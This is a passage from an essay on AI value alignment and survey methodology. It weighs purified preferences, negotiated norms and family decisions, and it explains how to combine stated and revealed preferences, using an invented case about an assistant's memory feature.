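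Infante and colleagues imagine Joe, who picks cake or fruit in a cafeteria depending on which is displayed more prominently. SuperReasoner is identical to Joe but has unlimited intelligence, information and self-control. He knows how healthy the fruit is and how much he would enjoy the cake. If these facts do not settle which is better for him, he still feels drawn to the more prominent item, and he breaks no principle of reasoning by choosing it. So perfect reasoning need not produce the stable preference that economists hope to recover through purification. They conclude that purification assumes an "inner rational agent" trapped inside a psychological shell, and that neither psychology nor the theory of rational choice gives grounds for believing in one.

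Some evidence suggests that people's preferences have gaps. *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* (Li, 2026) cites a study of two experiments in which about half the participants made choices that standard models of rational preference do not allow.

*The Econ within or the Econ above* defends purifying preferences without assuming an inner agent. It distinguishes procedural rationality, which concerns how a person reasons, from structural rationality, which concerns whether her attitudes fit together. On the structural account, purified preferences need not come from an inner agent. This answers the charge of bad psychology, but it doesn't solve the problem of the mug, because a person could make her attitudes coherent by valuing the mug at $3.12, $7.12 or anything in between.

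Some defenders of purified preferences also claim less for them than the criticism suggests. Hausman treats well-informed preferences only as evidence of well-being, and does not think that well-being consists of satisfying even these. In *On the Econ within*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) accept that he does not fully endorse the approach they attack.

People's reflection on their preferences can also be real rather than hypothetical. In the 1950s the statistician Leonard Savage noticed that two of his own preferences between gambles contradicted his theory of rational choice. He rewrote the gambles as a lottery with 100 numbered tickets and saw that, in each pair, the options differed only if one of the first 11 tickets came up. He decided to follow his theory, though he still felt drawn to his original answers. Researchers can observe preferences formed by this kind of reflection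 by showing people their conflicting answers and asking what they think now.

Bernheim and Rangel would object that the new answer is just another choice, made under its own conditions. If a smoker wants to quit in the morning and wants a cigarette at night, asking her in the morning which preference to trust is not a neutral way to decide. This is a good argument against automatically giving reflection priority, but it is less convincing when the person has learned something in the meantime, because the later answer is then better informed. Reflection should therefore count most when it corrects a false belief, and much less when it only changes the mood in which someone answers.

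### Values, roles and negotiated norms

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think preferences are the wrong target for AI, however well anyone purifies them. Their argument has roughly four steps:

1. People form preferences from values and reasons, and a record that someone prefers A to B leaves those reasons out.
2. Without the reasons, a developer cannot tell how the preference should extend to new situations.
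3. Some preferences are incomplete or change over time, and better information does not always determine which version an AI should follow.
4. An AI system performs a role, such as assistant or content moderator, in which its conduct affects people other than its user.

"Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment" concludes that an AI system should follow standards suited to its role, and that everyone with a stake in the system should negotiate those standards. On this view, a good assistant would admit when it is unsure what the user wants, leave hard choices to them, respect the values behind their requests and refuse to harm others. It would still need to learn the user's preferences to help them, but it would not treat those preferences as the standard for good conduct.

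They add that developers already do something like this. Raters who compare two answers for helpfulness or harmlessness judge whether each answer meets a standard, and need not want either answer themselves. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) accepts this reading but objects that developers fix the standard when they collect the ratings, while society continues to change.

Smart and colleagues make a related criticism of the field. Of the alignment papers they reviewed, 87 percent used some form of utility maximisation, which in their view commits researchers to treating values as individual, static and measurable on a single scale. They classed 66 percent of the papers as giving "thin" descriptions of values and 3 percent as giving "thick" ones, which describe a value in its social setting. The people who rated the papers agreed on this classification only 53 percent of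 the time, so these percentages are imprecise. Utility theory also commits researchers to less than Smart and colleagues suggest, since a person's utility function can rank outcomes for her whole family as well as for herself.

A preference theorist can reply more broadly that critics themselves appeal to preferences when they justify their standards. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest giving copyright holders a veto over models that copy their work, and say this could be understood as a policy that everyone "would reflectively prefer". *Position* (2026), a workshop paper that opposes aligning AI to aggregated preferences, defends its own minimum standards as what people aspire to when they reflect on the AI they would want. *Positive Alignment* (2026) warns that users might prefer flattery to truth, but most of those users would presumably say, if asked, that they do not want an assistant that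 deceives them. If this reply is right, the critics have shown only that hasty, selfish or ill-informed preferences are a bad target, which Harsanyi would have accepted.

The two sides still differ over what to do when interests conflict. Harsanyi proved that if every person and the AI obey the axioms of expected utility theory, and the AI prefers any option that everyone prefers, then it must maximise a weighted sum of people's utilities. Suppose 100 readers each gain 1 unit from a model that copies a novelist's work, and she loses 50. With equal weights the total is 100 − 50 = 50, so the model should copy it. If she has a veto, she can stop the copying despite the positive total. A preference theorist can reply that the readers would also want a veto if they thought they might become novelists, but that depends on how likely they think they are to become one. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues can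 defend the veto as a matter of respect for the novelist.

A weakness of negotiation is that the outcome depends on who takes part and what they can refuse. An AI company can leave a negotiation more easily than its users can. Li also warns that negotiation could deepen existing inequalities, because its quality depends on whether communities have the institutions to hold it. Agreed norms have more authority than a company's own, but only to the extent that the people who must live with them had a real say.

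### Families and communities that decide together

Interviewers usually question people one at a time, and raters usually judge AI answers alone. This suits a society where individuals make most decisions for themselves. If families make them in another country, the same private interviews will record only some of what goes into a decision there.

The standard of reflection can be biased in the same way. Infante and colleagues quote Hausman's list of flaws that distort preferences, including inattention, myopia, addiction and conformity. Inattention is a flaw almost anywhere, but conformity may not be if a person thinks her family's agreement is a good reason to change her mind.

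Suppose a woman shares an AI assistant with her husband's parents. On her own, she would turn its memory off. After the family talks it over, she supports leaving it on so that her mother-in-law doesn't have to explain her illnesses again. She may value the family's agreement for its own sake, be afraid to disagree, or have learned not to expect any privacy. Her answer would be the same in all three cases. An analyst who discards it as conformity is wrong in the first case, and one who accepts it as an expression of her culture is wrong in the second and perhaps the third.

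A standard based on individual reflection can accommodate much of this. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that many preferences depend on other people, as a parent's concern for a child does. A woman who has thought it through may want her family to decide. But the standard cannot accommodate a community that considers the family's decision binding even on a member who rejects it after reflection, and to that extent it is culturally partial.

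Giving families the last word would also be biased, because it favours whoever speaks for the family. A reasonable division is to let a household decide jointly about what it shares, such as reminders on a common device, while each member controls what she tells the assistant in confidence. Some communities would reject even that, and a better questionnaire could not resolve the disagreement because it would be about values.

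### The assistant's memory under each view

In the invented memory case, most users in both countries tell a pollster that they object to the memory, but 85 percent in country A and 90 percent in country B leave it on. Suppose the company turns memory off by default for a random group of new users, and 30 percent in A and 40 percent in B turn it on. If nobody deliberately does the opposite of the default, 30 percent in A want memory on under either default, 15 percent want it off under either, and 55 percent keep whichever default the company sets. In B the figures are 40, 10 and 50 percent.

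| What counts | What it implies here | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Choices | Respect the settings of the 45 percent in A and 50 percent in B who would choose the same under either default | What to do for everyone else |
| Considered statements | Ask people which rule they want for all users, and require permission if a majority in each country still objects after hearing the drawbacks | How to set the account of someone who objects to the rule but likes her own assistant's memory |
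| Reflective preferences | Explain the memory to users, show them their answer and their setting, and follow what they then decide | What to do for people whose answer changes again, or who answer differently with their family present |
| Negotiated norms | Let users, and the people they talk about, help to set standards for what an assistant may record | Who negotiates, and whether A and B may adopt different standards |

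On any of these views, the company could not treat the original 85 and 90 percent as approval, or hide the switch. The views also need not conflict over a user who knows about the memory, keeps it on and thinks companies should ask permission first. She has made a choice about her own account and stated an opinion about a rule, and the company can respect both.

The views differ on what the default should be for users who have never thought about memory. These users keep whatever default they are given, so their choices are no guide to what it should be. The poll results support turning memory off, although the poll did not include a question about a rule. Informed users might favour turning it on if most decide that the time it saves is worth the loss of privacy. A negotiated standard might require the assistant to ask before it remembers anything, as a considerate human assistant would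 before taking notes on a private conversation.

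## How to combine the two kinds of evidence

A company needs more information than a poll or a settings log provides on its own, whichever of these views it adopts. Economists combine survey answers and actual choices in one statistical model. Researchers can also collect the two together and check each against the other.

### One model for answers and choices

Transport planners often have to forecast demand for a service that few people have used. They can ask travellers about it, but travellers may not do what they say. Moshe Ben-Akiva and Takayuki Morikawa published a solution in 1990, now called joint estimation, which fits one model to both kinds of data. Morikawa, Ben-Akiva and Yamada, in *Forecasting Intercity Rail Ridership Using Revealed Preference and Stated Preference Data*, write it as two equations:

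value of an option in a real choice = β·x + α·w + ε

value of an option in the survey = β·x + γ·z + ν

Here x stands for features that matter in both settings, such as price, and β for the weights people give them. The terms with w and z cover influences found in only one setting, such as a new service that exists only in the survey. The random parts, ε and ν, can differ in size, so the model estimates μ, the ratio of their standard deviations, which is below 1 when the survey answers are noisier.

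The method assumes that the weights β are the same in both settings. Extra randomness in the survey shrinks every weight in the same proportion, which μ corrects. But suppose deleting conversations has a weight of 1 in both settings, while each extra dollar has a weight of −0.25 in people's purchases and −0.125 in the survey. Deletion is then worth $4 in purchases and $8 in the survey, and no value of μ can make the two values match. To test for this, researchers fit the data with separate weights and then with shared ones, and check whether sharing worsens the fit more than chance would explain.

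Morikawa and colleagues studied travellers on a Japanese intercity route who could go by train, bus or car. In a survey, the travellers also ranked the three options under hypothetical changes, such as more high-grade trains. Business travellers' real choices implied that they valued an hour of travel time at about 1,500 yen. The survey rankings implied 400 yen, and a model fitted to both kinds of data gave 560 yen.

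The published results suggest that the choices and the survey did not share the same weights, even though the joint figure looks like a reasonable compromise. With separate weights, the log-likelihood (a measure of fit, where closer to zero is better) was −149.25 for the choices and −271.18 for the survey. For the joint model, it was −427.59. The test statistic is twice the loss of fit, 2 × (427.59 − 149.25 − 271.18) = 14.3. The joint model has three fewer parameters, so if the weights were shared, chance would produce a statistic above 7.8 only 5 percent of the time.

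The mismatch may arise because the survey answers came only from bus and car passengers, while the real choices included train passengers. The test also treats the 434 survey answers as independent, although they came from no more than 114 people. *Combining RP and SP data* criticises a popular joint-estimation shortcut for making the same assumption.

Researchers can also use joint estimation to compare groups. Alsaleh, Farooq and Patterson (2026), in *Mobility Behaviour of Immigrants in Canada*, combined more than 80,000 trips recorded by the phones of 100 people with about 622 hypothetical scenarios. They estimated that immigrants valued travel time about 66 percent less than people born in Canada did. This value is a ratio of two weights, so a difference in how random the groups' choices were cannot explain the gap. A difference in income might explain it. The trip data also come from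 only 100 people, and recording many trips per person does not make up for the small sample.

In *Combining stated and revealed preferences, matched and unmatched*, Méango, Henry and colleagues (2025) avoid assuming shared weights. They use people's answers to sort them into types rather than to predict their behavior. Someone who reports a 90 percent chance of accepting a job at any wage differs from someone who reports 90 percent only when the wage is high, even if both exaggerate. Researchers can then compare the actual choices of people who gave similar answers.

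In one example, older Americans' answers implied that poor health would raise the chance of being out of work by about 24 percentage points. Actual choices showed a smaller effect, and the combined estimate was close to that smaller figure. The method assumes that the answers capture every hidden trait that affects both a person's health and decision to work.

*Hypothetical bias in stated choice experiments* (2021) describes using real choices to detect and reduce bias in survey answers. But real choices about an assistant's memory settings are also biased, because most people keep the default. A company that corrected its survey to match its settings log would build that bias into the result.

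### Correcting for how people use a scale

Surveys about AI often ask for ratings instead of choices. Morikawa, Ben-Akiva and McFadden (2002), in *Discrete choice models incorporating revealed preferences and psychometric data*, extended the joint model to include ratings. But the same rating can mean different things in different countries. *A Hard Test of Individual Heterogeneity in Response Scale Usage* gives the example of an economy that a Yemeni calls moderate but that may look destitute to a Kuwaiti.

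King, Murray and colleagues (2004), in *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research*, proposed a correction called anchoring vignettes. Respondents rate themselves and the people described in a set of vignettes. Everyone reads the same vignettes, so differences in how they rate those people reveal differences in how they use the scale.

A survey on AI memory could describe Lena, who leaves the memory on and has never looked at what it stores, and Omar, who turns it off before mentioning his health and deletes everything else each week. Respondents would rate Lena's, Omar's and their own concern about privacy from 1 to 7.

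| | Respondent in country A | Respondent in country B |
|---|---|---|
| Rating of Lena | 3 | 1 |
| Rating of Omar | 6 | 4 |
| Rating of herself | 5 | 5 |
| Corrected position | Between Lena and Omar | Above Omar |

Both respondents rate themselves 5, but only the one in B considers herself more concerned than Omar. The simplest correction replaces each self-rating with one of five positions: below Lena, level with her, between her and Omar, level with him, or above him. King and colleagues also offer a statistical model designed to reduce the cost of the survey. *Comparing Incomparable Survey Responses* adds methods for choosing the most useful vignettes, since each one lengthens the questionnaire.

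The correction needs two assumptions. The first, response consistency, is that people use the scale the same way for themselves as for Lena and Omar. It fails if, for example, people judge strangers more harshly than themselves. The second, vignette equivalence, is that people everywhere see the same level of concern in each description. It fails if families in B share phones, so that Omar's weekly deletions look like ordinary tidiness there but like anxiety in A.

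Tests of these assumptions have had mixed results. In 2011 Arthur van Soest and colleagues found that vignettes brought Irish students' ratings of their drinking closer to more objective measures of it. In the same year Teresa Bago d'Uva and colleagues rejected both assumptions in their main tests of older English people's ratings of their mental and physical functioning. A researcher studying AI should therefore check corrected ratings against something countable, such as how many stored conversations a person has deleted.

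### Randomising within each country

Vignettes cannot correct for a default or a missing option, but researchers can measure those effects by randomly assigning people in every country to different versions. Two wordings, two defaults (on or off) and two menus (with or without "ask me each time") make eight versions. If people in country A want the memory less than people in country B under all eight, the difference does not depend on which version the company used.

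This takes a large sample. With 2,000 people per country, each combination has 250 people, and a difference between the countries within one combination has a margin of error of about 9 percentage points. Dropping the least important variation may be better than leaving every combination with too few people.

The same people should answer the questions and make the choice, so that researchers can see who said one thing and did another. However, answering a question about privacy may prompt someone to check her settings. Méango and colleagues note that researchers often separate the questions from the choice for this reason. Researchers can instead have a random half of the participants answer first and the other half choose first, then compare the two groups' settings.

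### Showing people their own conflict

Linked data can identify a user who objects to the memory feature but leaves it on. The data can't show whether she would stand by her answer or her setting, so researchers can show her both and ask. The most developed experiments of this kind use lotteries, because economists have precise rules for what counts as a consistent choice between them.

Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, asked 110 people, mostly students, whether they wanted each of six rules to make choices for them. One rule was that someone who picks lottery A from A, B and C should also pick A when C is not on offer. Participants accepted the rules about 85 percent of the time. They accepted opposite rules, which were included to catch people who would agree to anything, about 10 percent of the time. Participants then chose between lotteries, and those who had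 accepted a rule broke it about as often as those who had not.

Participants then saw each rule they had accepted beside the choices that broke it. They could change the choices, drop the rule, do both or do nothing, and any of these decisions could affect their pay. They changed their choices to fit the rule in 47 percent of conflicts, dropped the rule in 13 percent, and left the conflict as it was in 37 percent.

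When people resolved a conflict, they usually kept the general principle and gave up the particular choice. But Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026) reanalysed the data in *Reconsidering mistakes* and found that people corrected their choices reliably more often for the real rules than for the opposite ones in only two of the six cases. They then repeated the experiment online with 451 Americans, using only the rule about lottery C. Participants who had accepted and broken this rule corrected 21 percent of their violations on average, compared with 7 percent for the opposite rule. The corresponding figures in the original laboratory data were 71 and 17 percent. About half the online participants had accepted the opposite rule, so many were probably paying little attention.

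In *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020) had 596 Cornell University students make hypothetical retirement investments, including some choices that were the same but described in different ways. They then showed the students where their choices were inconsistent. The 237 students who attended two sessions revised their choices 46 percent of the time when two had conflicted, but only 1.9 percent of the time when they already agreed. The rate of inconsistency fell from 22.4 to 8.4 percent.

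Benjamin and colleagues estimated that when students revised their choices, the variance of the random part of those choices fell by 70 percent. They found no systematic change in average willingness to take risks, though their estimates of that average were imprecise. If the same held for privacy, confrontation would give a company a more precise estimate of each user's preferences without changing a country's average.

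Participants may revise because they think the researchers want them to. The 1.9 percent figure does not rule this out, since only a visible conflict suggests that something needs fixing. Nielsen and Rehbeck's opposite rules are a better check, because they create the same kind of conflict without an appealing principle behind it. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) notes that such experiments involve some "education" or "preaching". Still, Bayle and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Humphrey and Kruse in which people kept breaking one of Leonard Savage's rules after reading his arguments for it.

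Unlike two lottery choices, a user's answer about privacy and her privacy setting may not conflict if her answer was about a rule for everyone. Researchers who confront people with an apparent conflict should therefore let them say that the two fit together, and ask them to explain why.

### A full design for the memory case

Suppose the company in the invented case wants to know whether users in A want the memory less than users in B do. It recruits 2,000 new users in each country who agree to let researchers link their answers to their settings.

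In pilot interviews, researchers ask 25 people in each country to explain the questions in their own words. If people in country B think "remember" refers to a single conversation, the researchers rewrite the question and test it again. If they cannot find wording that both groups understand the same way, they stop the comparison.

In the survey, each participant answers one of two versions of the question about memory, rates four statements about privacy concern, and rates how concerned Lena and Omar are. Participants also make eight hypothetical choices between assistants that differ in price and in how long they keep conversations. The researchers stop comparing the countries' concern scores if the four statements fail a test of measurement invariance, or if many people in either country rate Lena as more concerned than Omar. They stop comparing objections to the memory if the countries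 rank differently under the two versions of the question.

**Real choices.** The company turns the memory on by default for a random half of participants and off for the rest, with the switch in the same place in both countries. It records everyone's setting after a month. Half the participants take the survey before the month starts and half after it ends. Participants also decide whether to give up part of their study payment, at a randomly chosen price, to have their conversations deleted. If the same weights do not fit both the paid and the hypothetical choices in both countries, the researchers report the two kinds of choice separately. If the default changes which country uses the memory more, they report that and do not rank the countries.

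**Review.** Every participant then sees her answer beside her setting, even if the two match. She can change either, both or neither, and says why. If participants who started with the memory on still differ widely from those who started with it off, the review has not removed the default's influence, and the researchers cannot report a single figure for what people want on reflection.

The results might look like this:

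| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Object to the memory, first wording | 70% | 60% |
| Object to the memory, second wording | 62% | 54% |
| Have memory on after a month, on by default | 85% | 90% |
| Have memory on after a month, off by default | 30% | 40% |
| Have memory on after the review, on by default | 52% | 66% |
| Have memory on after the review, off by default | 44% | 58% |

Each percentage comes from about 1,000 people, so the differences between countries have margins of error of 3 to 4 points. Every row suggests that people in A want the memory less than people in B. The review shrinks the effect of the default from 55 to 8 points in A and from 50 to 8 in B. The researchers should therefore report that, after the review, 44 to 52 percent of participants in A and 58 to 66 percent in B had the memory on, depending on the default they started with. These figures describe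 new users who agreed to take part in a study, and they do not show that culture causes the difference between the countries.

### Costs and partial data

Paying participants can be inexpensive. Bayle and colleagues paid people £1.50 plus an average of £2.14 for a 15-minute online session. At that rate, paying 4,000 people for two sessions each would cost about £29,000. Laboratory sessions cost more per person, from about $14 in Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment to $40.25 in Benjamin and colleagues' study. Translation, interviews and the engineering needed to randomise defaults and link records would probably cost more than the payments.

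Confrontation also requires recruiting extra people, because only those with a conflict are informative. In Nielsen and Rehbeck's laboratory data, only 35 of the 110 participants had both accepted and broken the rule about lottery C.

A developer with only a survey can still randomise the wording, use vignettes and ask about specific trade-offs, but will not learn how many people would change a setting.

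A developer with only usage logs can randomise whether memory is on by default and see how many people override the setting. A one-question prompt in the app ("Did you know your assistant remembers past conversations?") would help identify people who leave memory on only because they don't know it exists.

Some developers have both a survey and logs but cannot link them. Méango and colleagues show that unlinked data generally give only a range of possible answers. In the original memory case, between 55 and 70 percent of users in A and between 50 and 60 percent in B objected to the memory but kept it on. The upper figures apply if every objector left it on. The ranges overlap, so the company could not tell in which country this was more common.
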